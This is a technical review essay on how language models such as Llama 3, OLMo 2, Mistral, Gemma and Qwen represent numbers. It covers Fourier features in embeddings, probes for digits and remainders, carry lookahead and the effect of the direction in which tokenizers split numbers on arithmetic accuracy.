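The probe learns the amplitude $A_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $\omega_j$ from the data. It decodes numbers accurately from the hidden states in most layers.

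### Misread numbers and arithmetic errors

Kadlčík and colleagues next looked for a connection between imprecise embeddings and wrong answers. They asked the models to add two numbers from 1 to 499 and to subtract a smaller number from a larger one, both between 1 and 999. Every input and answer was therefore a single token. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
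|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Phi-4 15B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They then calculated the share of wrong answers that came from problems with an input the sinusoidal probe had decoded incorrectly. For addition, this share ranged from 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all problems had such an input.

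In Llama 3 1B, misread numbers are overrepresented among addition errors but not among subtraction errors. The addition result depends on a single number, because 4 is the only misread number within the range of the addition problems. It appears in 0.4% of all possible pairs but in 4.6% of the errors, about 11 times as often as chance would predict. For subtraction, pairs containing 4, 977 or 999 make up 0.6% of the possible pairs and 0.39% of the errors.

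Kadlčík and colleagues found more direct evidence through an intervention. They froze the probe trained on Llama 3 1B and adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 to fit the probe's wave pattern better, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On problems with one of these four numbers as an input or answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

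The repair supports the view that the model uses the pattern, since better-fitting embeddings led to better answers. But it covers only four tokens in one small model, most of the errors remained, and the researchers call its scale anecdotal. A useful control would move the same embeddings equally far in another direction, such as towards a fitted straight line, to check whether the improvement depends on the waves.

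### What the universality claim covers

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as "almost perfectly universal" across language models. They compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 families in two ways.

Representational similarity analysis can compare embeddings from different models even though their dimensions differ and have no shared meaning. It measures how similar each pair of numbers is within each model, then checks whether these similarities agree between two models. For example, if 347 is closer to 357 than to 352 in one model, the same should hold in the other. For every pair of models, the similarities agreed more for number tokens than for a random sample of 1000 shared tokens. The Phi models matched the others less closely.

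For the other comparison, Štefánik and colleagues ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight models. The researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, as the highest one that still gave perfect agreement, so the finding sounds neater than it is. The agreement is still far beyond chance. The transform of 1000 numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, so two unrelated rankings would share fewer than ten of their top 63 on average.

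Random tokens showed no such agreement, but this is a weak control. They have no natural order, so a Fourier transform along an arbitrary list of them mostly measures noise. The control confirms that the method doesn't produce agreement from noise, but it can't show that numbers differ from other ordered items.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether models encode a number the same way across layers. They trained probes on hidden states from six models processing recipes, dated legal texts, medical codes and mathematical questions. The two sinusoidal probes recovered the number with more than 90% accuracy in most cases, and the weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, again except for the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on every layer but one were close to 100% accurate on the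 omitted layer when it was a middle layer. The same approach partly works for longer numbers, whose earlier chunks can be recovered at the last token.

Each layer only adds to the existing hidden state, which helps explain the transfer between layers. Štefánik and colleagues trace most of the consistency to this carry-over. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attention output largely lacks the wave pattern, and the small per-position network after attention restores much of the pattern. The first and last layers differ because they spread a number's value over many waves, whereas the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B concentrate it in a few.

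All the models in the study have one token for each number from 0 to 999, and the methods depend on this. The stricter probe has a fixed list of labels from 0 to 999, and the spectra require an embedding for each number. A model with a single-digit tokenizer couldn't be included in the comparison of the top 63 frequencies, because its ten digit embeddings allow only five periods. Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 may agree because they split numbers the same way, because they were trained on similar text, or both. A study of these models alone cannot separate these explanations or show that the geometry is independent of the tokenizer.

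Fu and colleagues tested a wider range of systems, including GPT-2, Mamba and GloVe, a 2014 method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence counts, and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one. The spikes therefore don't require an exact 0-to-999 vocabulary, as results from GPT-2 had already shown. But this comparison also relies on systems that store most numbers below 1000 as single entries.

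### OLMo 2 32B, a model without the waves

A complete vocabulary doesn't always lead to a wave-like code. OLMo 2 32B has the same thousand number tokens as the smaller OLMo 2 models and gets only 1 in 2000 additions wrong, but Kadlčík and colleagues found little regularity in its number embeddings. Their Fourier spectrum lacks the few dominant frequencies seen in the other models, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them.

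Neither size alone nor the tokenizer can explain the exception, because Llama 3 70B is more than twice as large and OLMo 2 13B uses the same tokenizer, yet both show clear waves. Kadlčík and colleagues offer no explanation, but they conclude that the exception casts doubt on earlier generalisations about Fourier features.

The exception also weakens the link between wave-like embeddings and arithmetic. OLMo 2 1B has the wave pattern and gets 22% of additions wrong, while OLMo 2 32B lacks it and hardly ever fails. A model evidently doesn't need regular embeddings to add numbers below 500. OLMo 2 32B may still use waves internally, since its first layers could convert irregular embeddings into a wave-like code in the hidden states. Kadlčík and colleagues examined only this model's embeddings. Their result also doesn't rule out that the last digit can be read from those embeddings. The sinusoidal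 probe has to identify the exact number out of 1000, and embeddings that fail this test could still pass a simpler one for remainders.

Štefánik and colleagues didn't pursue these possibilities in the universality study. They excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, which left out OLMo 2 32B, the known exception, although all five researchers behind the earlier paper also worked on this one. OLMo 2 32B spreads its power so evenly across frequencies that including it would probably have broken the perfect agreement on 63 frequencies. "Almost perfectly universal" is therefore a fair description of the eight models tested, but not of every model with a three-digit tokenizer.

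### Remainders in eight pre-trained models

Probes for remainders work whether or not a vocabulary has gaps, so they can be used to compare complete and incomplete vocabularies. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the number embeddings of eight models. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for each divisor $T$, starting with 2, 5 and 10. The second column shows how many numbers below 1000 are single tokens.

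| Model | Number tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | 9.6 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | 4.0 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
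| Llama 3.2 3B | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, every model scores at least 98.4%, whether or not its vocabulary has gaps. These remainders depend only on the last digit, so any linearly readable code for that digit is enough to score well. Both a digit-wise circle and a helix are therefore consistent with these scores.

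The column for 4 is more informative, because the remainder depends on the last two digits together. If an embedding were simply a sum of separate vectors for the hundreds, tens and units digits, as in a digit-wise code, then a linear probe's score for remainder 0 minus its score for remainder 2 would also be a sum, with one contribution from each digit. The numbers 0 and 12 leave remainder 0, and 2 and 10 leave remainder 2, but both pairs contain the same digits in the same positions, with a 0 and a 1 in the tens place and a 0 and a 2 in the units place. The score differences would therefore add up to the same total for both pairs. Correct answers would require a positive total for 0 and 12 and a negative one for 2 and 10, so the probe would get at least one of the four numbers wrong.

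By the same argument, such a probe can be right at most 80% of the time over all numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a kappa of 73%. Adding a straight line for size wouldn't raise this limit, because a number's value is itself a sum of contributions from its digits. All five models with at least 999 number tokens exceed the limit, and Llama 3.2 3B reaches 98.8%, so their embeddings must contain something that depends on the tens and units digits jointly.

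Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, can't explain these scores either. Among numbers with the same units digit, such as 0, 10, 20 and 30, the remainder on division by 4 alternates between two values. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 stay fixed across such numbers, and the period-100 circle turns too slowly to match the alternation. A wave of period 4 would match it. Both proposed codes therefore leave out part of what these embeddings contain, even if they describe the largest components well.

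Remainders for 3 and 9 depend on the sum of all the digits, and those for 7 on a weighted sum, so separate digit codes don't make them readable either. Scores for 3 range from below zero in both GPT-2 models to almost 100% in Mamba-2.8B and Llama 3 8B. For 7 and 9, only DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Many of the other scores for 7 are clearly negative, probably because numbers with similar embeddings lead the probe to the wrong answer. The closest neighbours of 347 are likely to include 346, 348, 337, 357, 247 and 447, and none leaves the same remainder as 347 when divided by 7.

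Fu and colleagues associate the extra remainders with larger or newer models. Size alone doesn't explain them, since Mamba-2.8B far outscores Falcon-Mamba-7B on division by 3. A complete vocabulary doesn't explain them either. Mamba-2.8B lacks tokens for 123 of the numbers below 1000, yet it also outscores Llama 3.2 3B, which has them all. The eight models differ in training text, architecture and size as well as vocabulary, so the table isn't enough to identify the cause. However, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 both have a token for every number up to 999, and only DeepSeek-V3 has readable remainders for 7 and 9, so having those tokens cannot by itself explain the difference.

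## Single-digit tokenizers: Mistral, Gemma and early Llama models

Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 2 have an embedding for each digit but none for a multi-digit number such as 347, so Fu and colleagues' probes on the embeddings of numbers up to 999 cannot be repeated on these models. Any representation of the whole number has to form in the hidden states, where attention combines information from the digits.

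A hidden state contains nothing about later tokens, so the hidden state at the 7 is the same whether the number is 347 or 3471. At the 7, the model can record the current digit and the digits before it. If the number is 347, the 7 is the units digit, the 4 is the tens digit and the 3 is the hundreds digit.

### Reading digits with a circular probe

Levy and Geva first examined the arithmetic errors of Llama 3 8B. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared positions on a number line, it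 should be much less accurate on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 221.

They therefore looked for a separate circle for each digit. They fitted their two-row matrix for each digit position $i$, and did so in many bases $b$ besides 10:

$$P_i = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{x} \left\| P\,h(x) - \text{circle}_b(x_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the number $x$, $x_i$ is the digit, and $\text{circle}_b$ is the digit circle with $b$ points instead of ten.

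They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, with no other text. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows some of the bases they tried. The averages leave out the earliest layers, where attention has had little chance to combine tokens.

| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
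|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Counting only fully correct numbers puts small bases at a disadvantage because they need more digits (2,000 has eleven in base 2). But base 14 also fails, even though no number in the test needs more than three digits in that base, so the scoring alone does not explain the advantage of base 10.

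The failure in base 2000 is less informative, because a probe that uses a single circle can fail even when the exact value is present. Base 2000 puts all the numbers on one circle, 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe has to get the angle right to within 0.09 degrees. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact values from Llama 3's embeddings with a probe that combines many waves.

The Llama 3 probes also partly worked on number words, which were not in their training data. At layer 14, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

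### What the matching scores show

The two models have similar averages, 0.91 and 0.92, but their tokenizers give them different starting points. In Llama 3, the single token 347 identifies all three digits before the first layer runs. In Mistral, the last token is only the 7, so attention has to copy the 4 and the 3 from earlier tokens. Attention heads that copy information from one, two and three tokens back would be enough, and such heads are also useful for ordinary text.

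This contrast is less clear for the numbers from 1000 to 2000, which make up half of the test numbers. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so it splits 1347 into 134 and 7, and the last token is a single units digit, as in Mistral. Levy and Geva don't give separate scores for numbers below and above 1000, so Llama 3's score of 0.91 covers both ranges.

The results for base 5 show that separate codes for the decimal digits can't be the whole story in either model. The last base-5 digit of a number depends only on its units digit. The next one is the remainder of

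$$2t + c$$

on division by 5, where $t$ is the tens digit and $c$ is 1 if the units digit is 5 or more and 0 otherwise. For 342 this gives 3, and for 347 it gives 4.

If the hidden state were a sum of one vector per decimal digit, the probe's output would also be a sum of separate contributions, as with remainders on division by 4. Moving from 342 to 347 should turn the point on the circle by 72 degrees. But in a sum, changing the units digit from 2 to 7 shifts the point by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the tens digit is. A shift that brings the point closer to the correct position for one tens digit takes it farther away for another. The best fit therefore lands halfway between the two candidate positions and gets this base-5 digit right about half the time.

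Accuracy on whole numbers in base 5 could then be at most about 50%. Both models exceed this on average, and Mistral reaches 98% in its best layer. Its hidden states must therefore contain something that depends jointly on the tens and units digits, as the embeddings of Llama 3 do. A wave of period 25 would provide the missing base-5 digit, but neither the digit-wise circles nor the helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 includes one.

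### Why ten digit vectors always fit a circle

The probe scores also can't establish that the digits lie on circles. Take the digit embeddings first. Let $E$ be a matrix whose ten columns are the vectors for 0 to 9, and let $C$ be the $2 \times 10$ matrix of target points on the circle. If the ten vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the probe

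$$P = C\,(E^T E)^{-1} E^T$$

gives $PE = C$. Every digit lands exactly on its target. The formula works for any $C$, so another probe could place the same ten vectors along a line, at the points of a star, or around a circle in scrambled order. Ten random vectors in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so they would pass the test as well.

Testing on unseen numbers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that Mistral's hidden state at the end of 347 is

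$$h = e_7 + A\,e_4 + B\,e_3$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the matrices with which attention copies digits from one and two tokens back. If the thirty vectors that can appear in this sum are linearly independent, a probe can read the $A\,e_t$ part, ignore the rest and place every tens digit on a perfect circle. It will succeed on new numbers too, because it has seen each digit in each position many times. Completely unstructured digit vectors could thus give perfect accuracy in base 10.

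The success of Levy and Geva's base-10 probe rules out some shapes. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small multiplication model, cites earlier work by Bai and colleagues that found digits arranged as a pentagonal prism. If one pentagon holds the even digits and the other the odd ones, this shape combines a wave of period 5 with one of period 2. All ten digits are distinct, but there is no wave of period 10, so the probe would fail.

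Levy and Geva also report that circular probes worked better than linear ones, which they connect with evidence for non-linear features. But vectors with no circular order could produce the same advantage. For example, suppose ten digit vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with equal noise in every dimension. A probe that spaces the digits evenly along a line, one unit apart, has a margin of 0.5 before it rounds to the wrong digit, and it multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{82.5} \approx 9.1$. A probe that spaces them evenly around a unit circle has a margin of $\sin 18^\circ \approx 0.31$, but it multiplies the noise by only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. The circular probe therefore tolerates about 2.5 times as much noise.

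Measurements that don't impose a circle would give better evidence. Researchers could check whether the vector for 9 is as close to the vector for 0 as to the vector for 8. They could also fit the probe to nine digits and check whether the tenth lands in the right gap. Levy and Geva offer some evidence of this kind, but only for Llama 3. In a PCA plot of its second layer, the numbers form two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and a larger one for the whole range. When Levy and Geva averaged the fifth-layer states of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages formed a circular pattern.

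*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) compares embeddings directly in the Llama 2 7B chat model and finds irregular distances between the numbers from 1 to 10. The vector for 5 is closer to the vector for "fifteen" than many digits' vectors are to those of their own names. These distances make it unlikely that a circle dominates the digit embeddings, but a weaker circle could still exist. It would occupy only two of the 4,096 dimensions, so it might not show up in distances measured across all of them.

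### Flipping digits in Llama 3

Levy and Geva ran their half-turn intervention only on Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts of the form "347 + 0 =" for every number from 0 to 999. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the number's hidden state that lay in one digit's plane. The exact target was the same number with 5 added to that digit, modulo 10, and the other digits unchanged.

An answer counted as "close" if it missed the target by at most about one step of the flipped digit, which is 100 for the hundreds digit and 1 for the units digit.

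| Flipped digit | Exact target | Close to target |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

For comparison, an intervention along a straight line for the number's value hit the exact target less than 1% of the time, and a random number would hit it 0.1% of the time. A random answer would be close to the target about 19% of the time for the hundreds digit, but only about 2% for the tens and 0.3% for the units. The intervention's rates of close answers were similar for all three digits, so the results for tens and units are much stronger than the result for hundreds.

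The planes clearly affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the digits form a circle. Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, and this amplification makes the method work on unstructured vectors too. In the earlier example of ten digit vectors at right angles, let a digit's score be the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Reversing the plane for a 7 without amplification gives the 7 a score of 0.6 and the 2 a score of 0.4. With a factor of 19, the 2 scores 4.0, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 3.2, and the 7 scores −3. That would produce some exact hits and many near misses, as in the experiment.

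Levy and Geva amplified the reversal because they suspected that the model represents numbers in several ways at once, a possibility they list as a limitation. If the plane contained all the model's information about the digit, reversing the plane without amplification should be enough.

The same test would be harder to interpret in Mistral, because Mistral can answer "347 + 0 =" by copying the 3, the 4 and the 7 from their own tokens, without using the record assembled at the 7. The perfect score in its best layer shows that the digits can be read there, but no experiment has shown that Mistral uses them in this form.

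### Writing the answer one digit at a time

The tokenizer makes a clearer difference when the model writes a result. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 writes 578 as one token and has to determine all three digits at once. Mistral and Gemma write the 5 first and can determine the 7 and the 8 in later steps.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, measured which digits of the result a model has available before it writes anything. They used 5,000 additions of two three-digit numbers and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered all three digits with high accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, they recovered the first digit well and the second less accurately. Their accuracy for the last digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer, compared with about 0.1 for guessing.

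The first digit can depend on the last one through carrying. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on a carry from the units. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look ahead by only one digit. For $k$ numbers, let $s$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. The carry that column passes on must lie between

$$\left\lfloor \frac{s}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{s + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

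If the two values agree, that value is the carry. If they differ, the model picks one of them at random. When two numbers are added, the values differ only when $s$ is 9.

The researchers predict from this rule that a model gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The match between prediction and results looks closer than it should, because the calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so a model that guesses in those cases would be right 95% of the time overall. Gemma beats that figure with or without an example, and Mistral beats it only with one.

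Sets of 100 problems with different carries show where the errors occur. When one digit of lookahead was enough, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. The table covers the problems whose tens digits sum to 9.

| Model | Carry from the units | No carry from the units |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 86% |

Errors are concentrated in the cases the rule identifies. But a model that ignored the units digits would make the same prediction in both columns, so its two scores would add up to about 100%, however biased the prediction. The scores add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma. Both models therefore use some information from two digits away, even though linear probes barely detect the last digit of the result.

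The same limit appears in Llama 3 when a result is too long for one token. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit additions, whose results take two tokens of three digits each. Its accuracy was high when the carry into the first token came directly from the next digit, but accuracy on the last digit of that token fell sharply when the carry started one digit further to the right. So the short lookahead isn't unique to single-digit tokenizers. The limit doesn't appear in Llama 3 for results below 1000 because all their digits are in one token.

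Training may explain the difference at the first step. In their later paper on output supervision, Baeumel and colleagues point out that training scores a model on one token at a time. A model with a single-digit tokenizer therefore gains nothing at the first step from working out the last digit, unless that digit affects the first one.

### Digit-position circuits

A readable digit may still play no part in a calculation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of MLP neurons that each determine one digit of the result. They gave models three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying. For each neuron, they computed a Fisher score, which measures how well the neuron's activation distinguishes between the calculations at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. Neurons above a threshold formed the circuit for that position.

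To test a circuit, they transplanted its activations from one problem to another. Suppose the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of problems.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
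|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the best threshold for each circuit. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, the addition circuits cover about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer on average. Even so, the changes were selective. Transplanting the hundreds circuit in this model raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, while the probabilities of most other combinations of old and new digits rose by less than one percentage point.

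The circuits don't seem to handle carrying. Transplanting the units circuit from 347 + 415, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 shifted the probability mostly to 572. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the shift would have been towards 582.

All the models in the table have three-digit tokenizers. Gemma 2 9B, the study's single-digit model, had different circuits. Its hundreds circuit contained 70–90% of the MLP neurons per layer and lasted until the final layer. Its tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically. No neurons passed the threshold for a units circuit. This fits a model that predicts the hundreds digit next and uses the tens only to determine whether there is a carry.

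Baeumel and colleagues report changes in probability for Gemma, but not how often its answer changed. Transplanting the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the new hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. They call this result somewhat trivial because the transplant replaces most of the MLP neurons.

Gemma has only one full digit-position circuit when it writes the first digit, so the paper overstates the result for Gemma when it concludes that these circuits exist regardless of the tokenizer. The 2026 paper by three of the same researchers describes the finding more accurately as three pathways in models with multi-digit tokens and one in models that split every digit.

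These experiments also don't determine the geometry of the digit representations. Some neurons in Llama 3's units circuit respond to whether the result is even, which matches a wave of period 2, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. Both kinds of neuron could read a digit from a circle, a helix or unstructured digit vectors.

### Direct evidence from Qwen and Gemma

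In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, which uses a single-digit tokenizer, add three ten-digit numbers. They recorded the final layer's hidden state just before the model produced the fifth digit of the sum. To examine the geometry of these states, they mapped them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

The states formed ten clusters, one around each digit's output vector. Each cluster split into three strands, one for each incoming carry (0, 1 or 2). The clusters followed digit order, so a state on its way from 3 to 4 lay between those two clusters. Because 0 and 9 were far apart, the digits formed a chain rather than a closed circle.

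UMAP can distort long distances, so the gap on the map is weak evidence by itself. Wen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis in the full 2,560-dimensional space. States with the same column sum were again ordered by carry, with exceptions where the path would cross from 9 to 0. These exceptions are further evidence for the gap. The conclusion is still limited to the final layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so its states have to cluster around the output vectors. A digit circle could exist in earlier layers and disappear by the final one.

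The same states contain a good deal of information about the calculation. Probes recovered the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6%. To explain the model's errors, Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the estimate is noisy, errors should be common when $\Phi$ is near a whole number and rare when it is near 1.5, and the observed errors followed this pattern. The best fit had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

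Pushing a hidden state towards the strand for a higher or lower carry also changed the digit Qwen produced. In the reported examples, a smaller push was enough for states near a boundary than for states deep inside a cluster, which supports the idea that the model uses a graded signal.

The noise level, however, is also what a one-digit lookahead would produce. Suppose Qwen used only $r_1$ and replaced all later columns with their average. A random digit has a variance of 8.25, so with three numbers the ignored part would have a standard deviation of about

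$$\frac{\sqrt{3 \times 8.25}}{100} \approx 0.05$$

The error curve for three numbers therefore fits both a noisy estimate of the full carry and a precise estimate based on one column. For four and five numbers, the fitted noise rises to 0.12 and 0.25, but a precise one-column estimate would give only about 0.06 for both, so a short lookahead can't explain those errors by itself.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B represent numbers in ordinary web text. They labeled each number with its order of magnitude, which for whole numbers is one less than the number of digits. Linear probes partly predicted this label on unseen examples, with a best $R^2$ of 0.54 and 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.69 for Qwen.

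Bassi and Tomar averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude and found that it took four or five dimensions to capture 90% of the variation between the averages. The orders of magnitude weren't in sequence along the main directions. By contrast, the columns of a text table formed a nearly one-dimensional curve in the same models.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves form when a model can determine a quantity from the token itself, and that the shapes are messier when it has to combine information from several positions. A single-digit model has to do this for order of magnitude, because 347 and 34,700 start with the same token. They didn't test a model with a three-digit tokenizer, where 7, 47 and 347 are each a single token, so the tokenizer's role in this result remains untested.

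## Numbers that span several tokens, and the jumps at 10 and 100

A three-digit tokenizer only postpones the problem of combining several positions until 1000. From there upward, Llama 3 has to combine tokens as Mistral and Gemma do, and which tokens it combines depends on where the tokenizer splits the number. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps 347 as one token but splits 34700 into 347 and 00, so the same token stands for 347 in the first number and 34700 in the second.

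### Cutting from the left or from the right

A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4, while one that groups them from the right splits it into 1 and 234.

| Number | Cut from the left | Value of the chunk 123 | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 123 \| 4 | 1,230 | 1 \| 234 |
| 12345 | 123 \| 45 | 12,300 | 12 \| 345 |
| 123456 | 123 \| 456 | 123,000 | 123 \| 456 |
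| 1234567 | 123 \| 456 \| 7 | 1,230,000 | 1 \| 234 \| 567 |

When a number is split into chunks from the left, each further digit multiplies the value of the first chunk by ten. Splitting from the right fixes the place values at the end of the number, so the last chunk always counts units and the one before it thousands. Under either scheme, a model that reads from left to right can't determine how many chunks will follow, so the difference only becomes useful towards the end of the number.

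Llama 3 splits numbers from the left into chunks of up to three digits, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45 (Hugging Face, *From Digits to Decisions*). *IGC* (2025), a paper on building an exact calculator into a language model, found the same rule in Llama 3.1 8B. Because a digit's position in its chunk doesn't reveal its place value, the calculator needs an extra step that finds the end of the number and shifts the digits accordingly.

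Trinity Large's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of digits starting from the right. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the developers' first search pattern for this took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with a multi-stage procedure that first limits each string to 510 digits.

It is uncertain whether Claude's tokenizer splits numbers from the left or from the right. Hugging Face mentions a rumour that it splits from the right. Token counts from Anthropic's counting service rise once every three digits, but they would do so in either case, because both schemes split a $k$-digit number into $k/3$ chunks, rounded up.

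Chunks can also begin with zeros. Singh and Strouse note that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. That makes 1,110 tokens, 110 more than the numbers from 0 to 999, because strings with leading zeros, such as 069, have their own tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary also contains 069. The embedding studies of 0 to 999 cover only one token per number, so they don't establish whether 069 lies near 69 on the model's circles.

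### How the direction affects addition

Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits numbers into tokens starting from the left, on sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits. They inserted commas to force splits from the right, which works because no token combines a comma with digits. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5, other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, but separators that grouped digits from the left did not help.

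The cuts from the left did most damage when the answer had more digits than either number. GPT-3.5 then solved only 8.25% of the problems. In nearly all the others it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. One of the paper's examples suggests why:

- The problem 8302080 + 3529456 reaches the model as 830 | 208 | 0 and 352 | 945 | 6.
- Adding chunk by chunk, with carries, gives 1183, 153 and 6.
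- The answer, 11831536, has to come out as 118 | 315 | 36.

The fourth digit, 3, belongs to the sum of the two numbers' first chunks, but the model has to write it at the start of the answer's second chunk.

Later tests on Llama models found similar effects. Hugging Face changed the direction in which Llama 3 8B Instruct's tokenizer splits numbers, without retraining the model, and average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports a gain for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten-digit addition and subtraction.

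Hugging Face also trained models with about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch. The model whose tokenizer cut numbers from the right scored 0.11 on three-digit and 0.05 on five-digit arithmetic, compared with 0.07 and 0.03 for the model whose tokenizer cut from the left. It also led by 0.03 on one-digit problems, where both schemes cut whole numbers identically, so some of the advantage may come from random variation between training runs.

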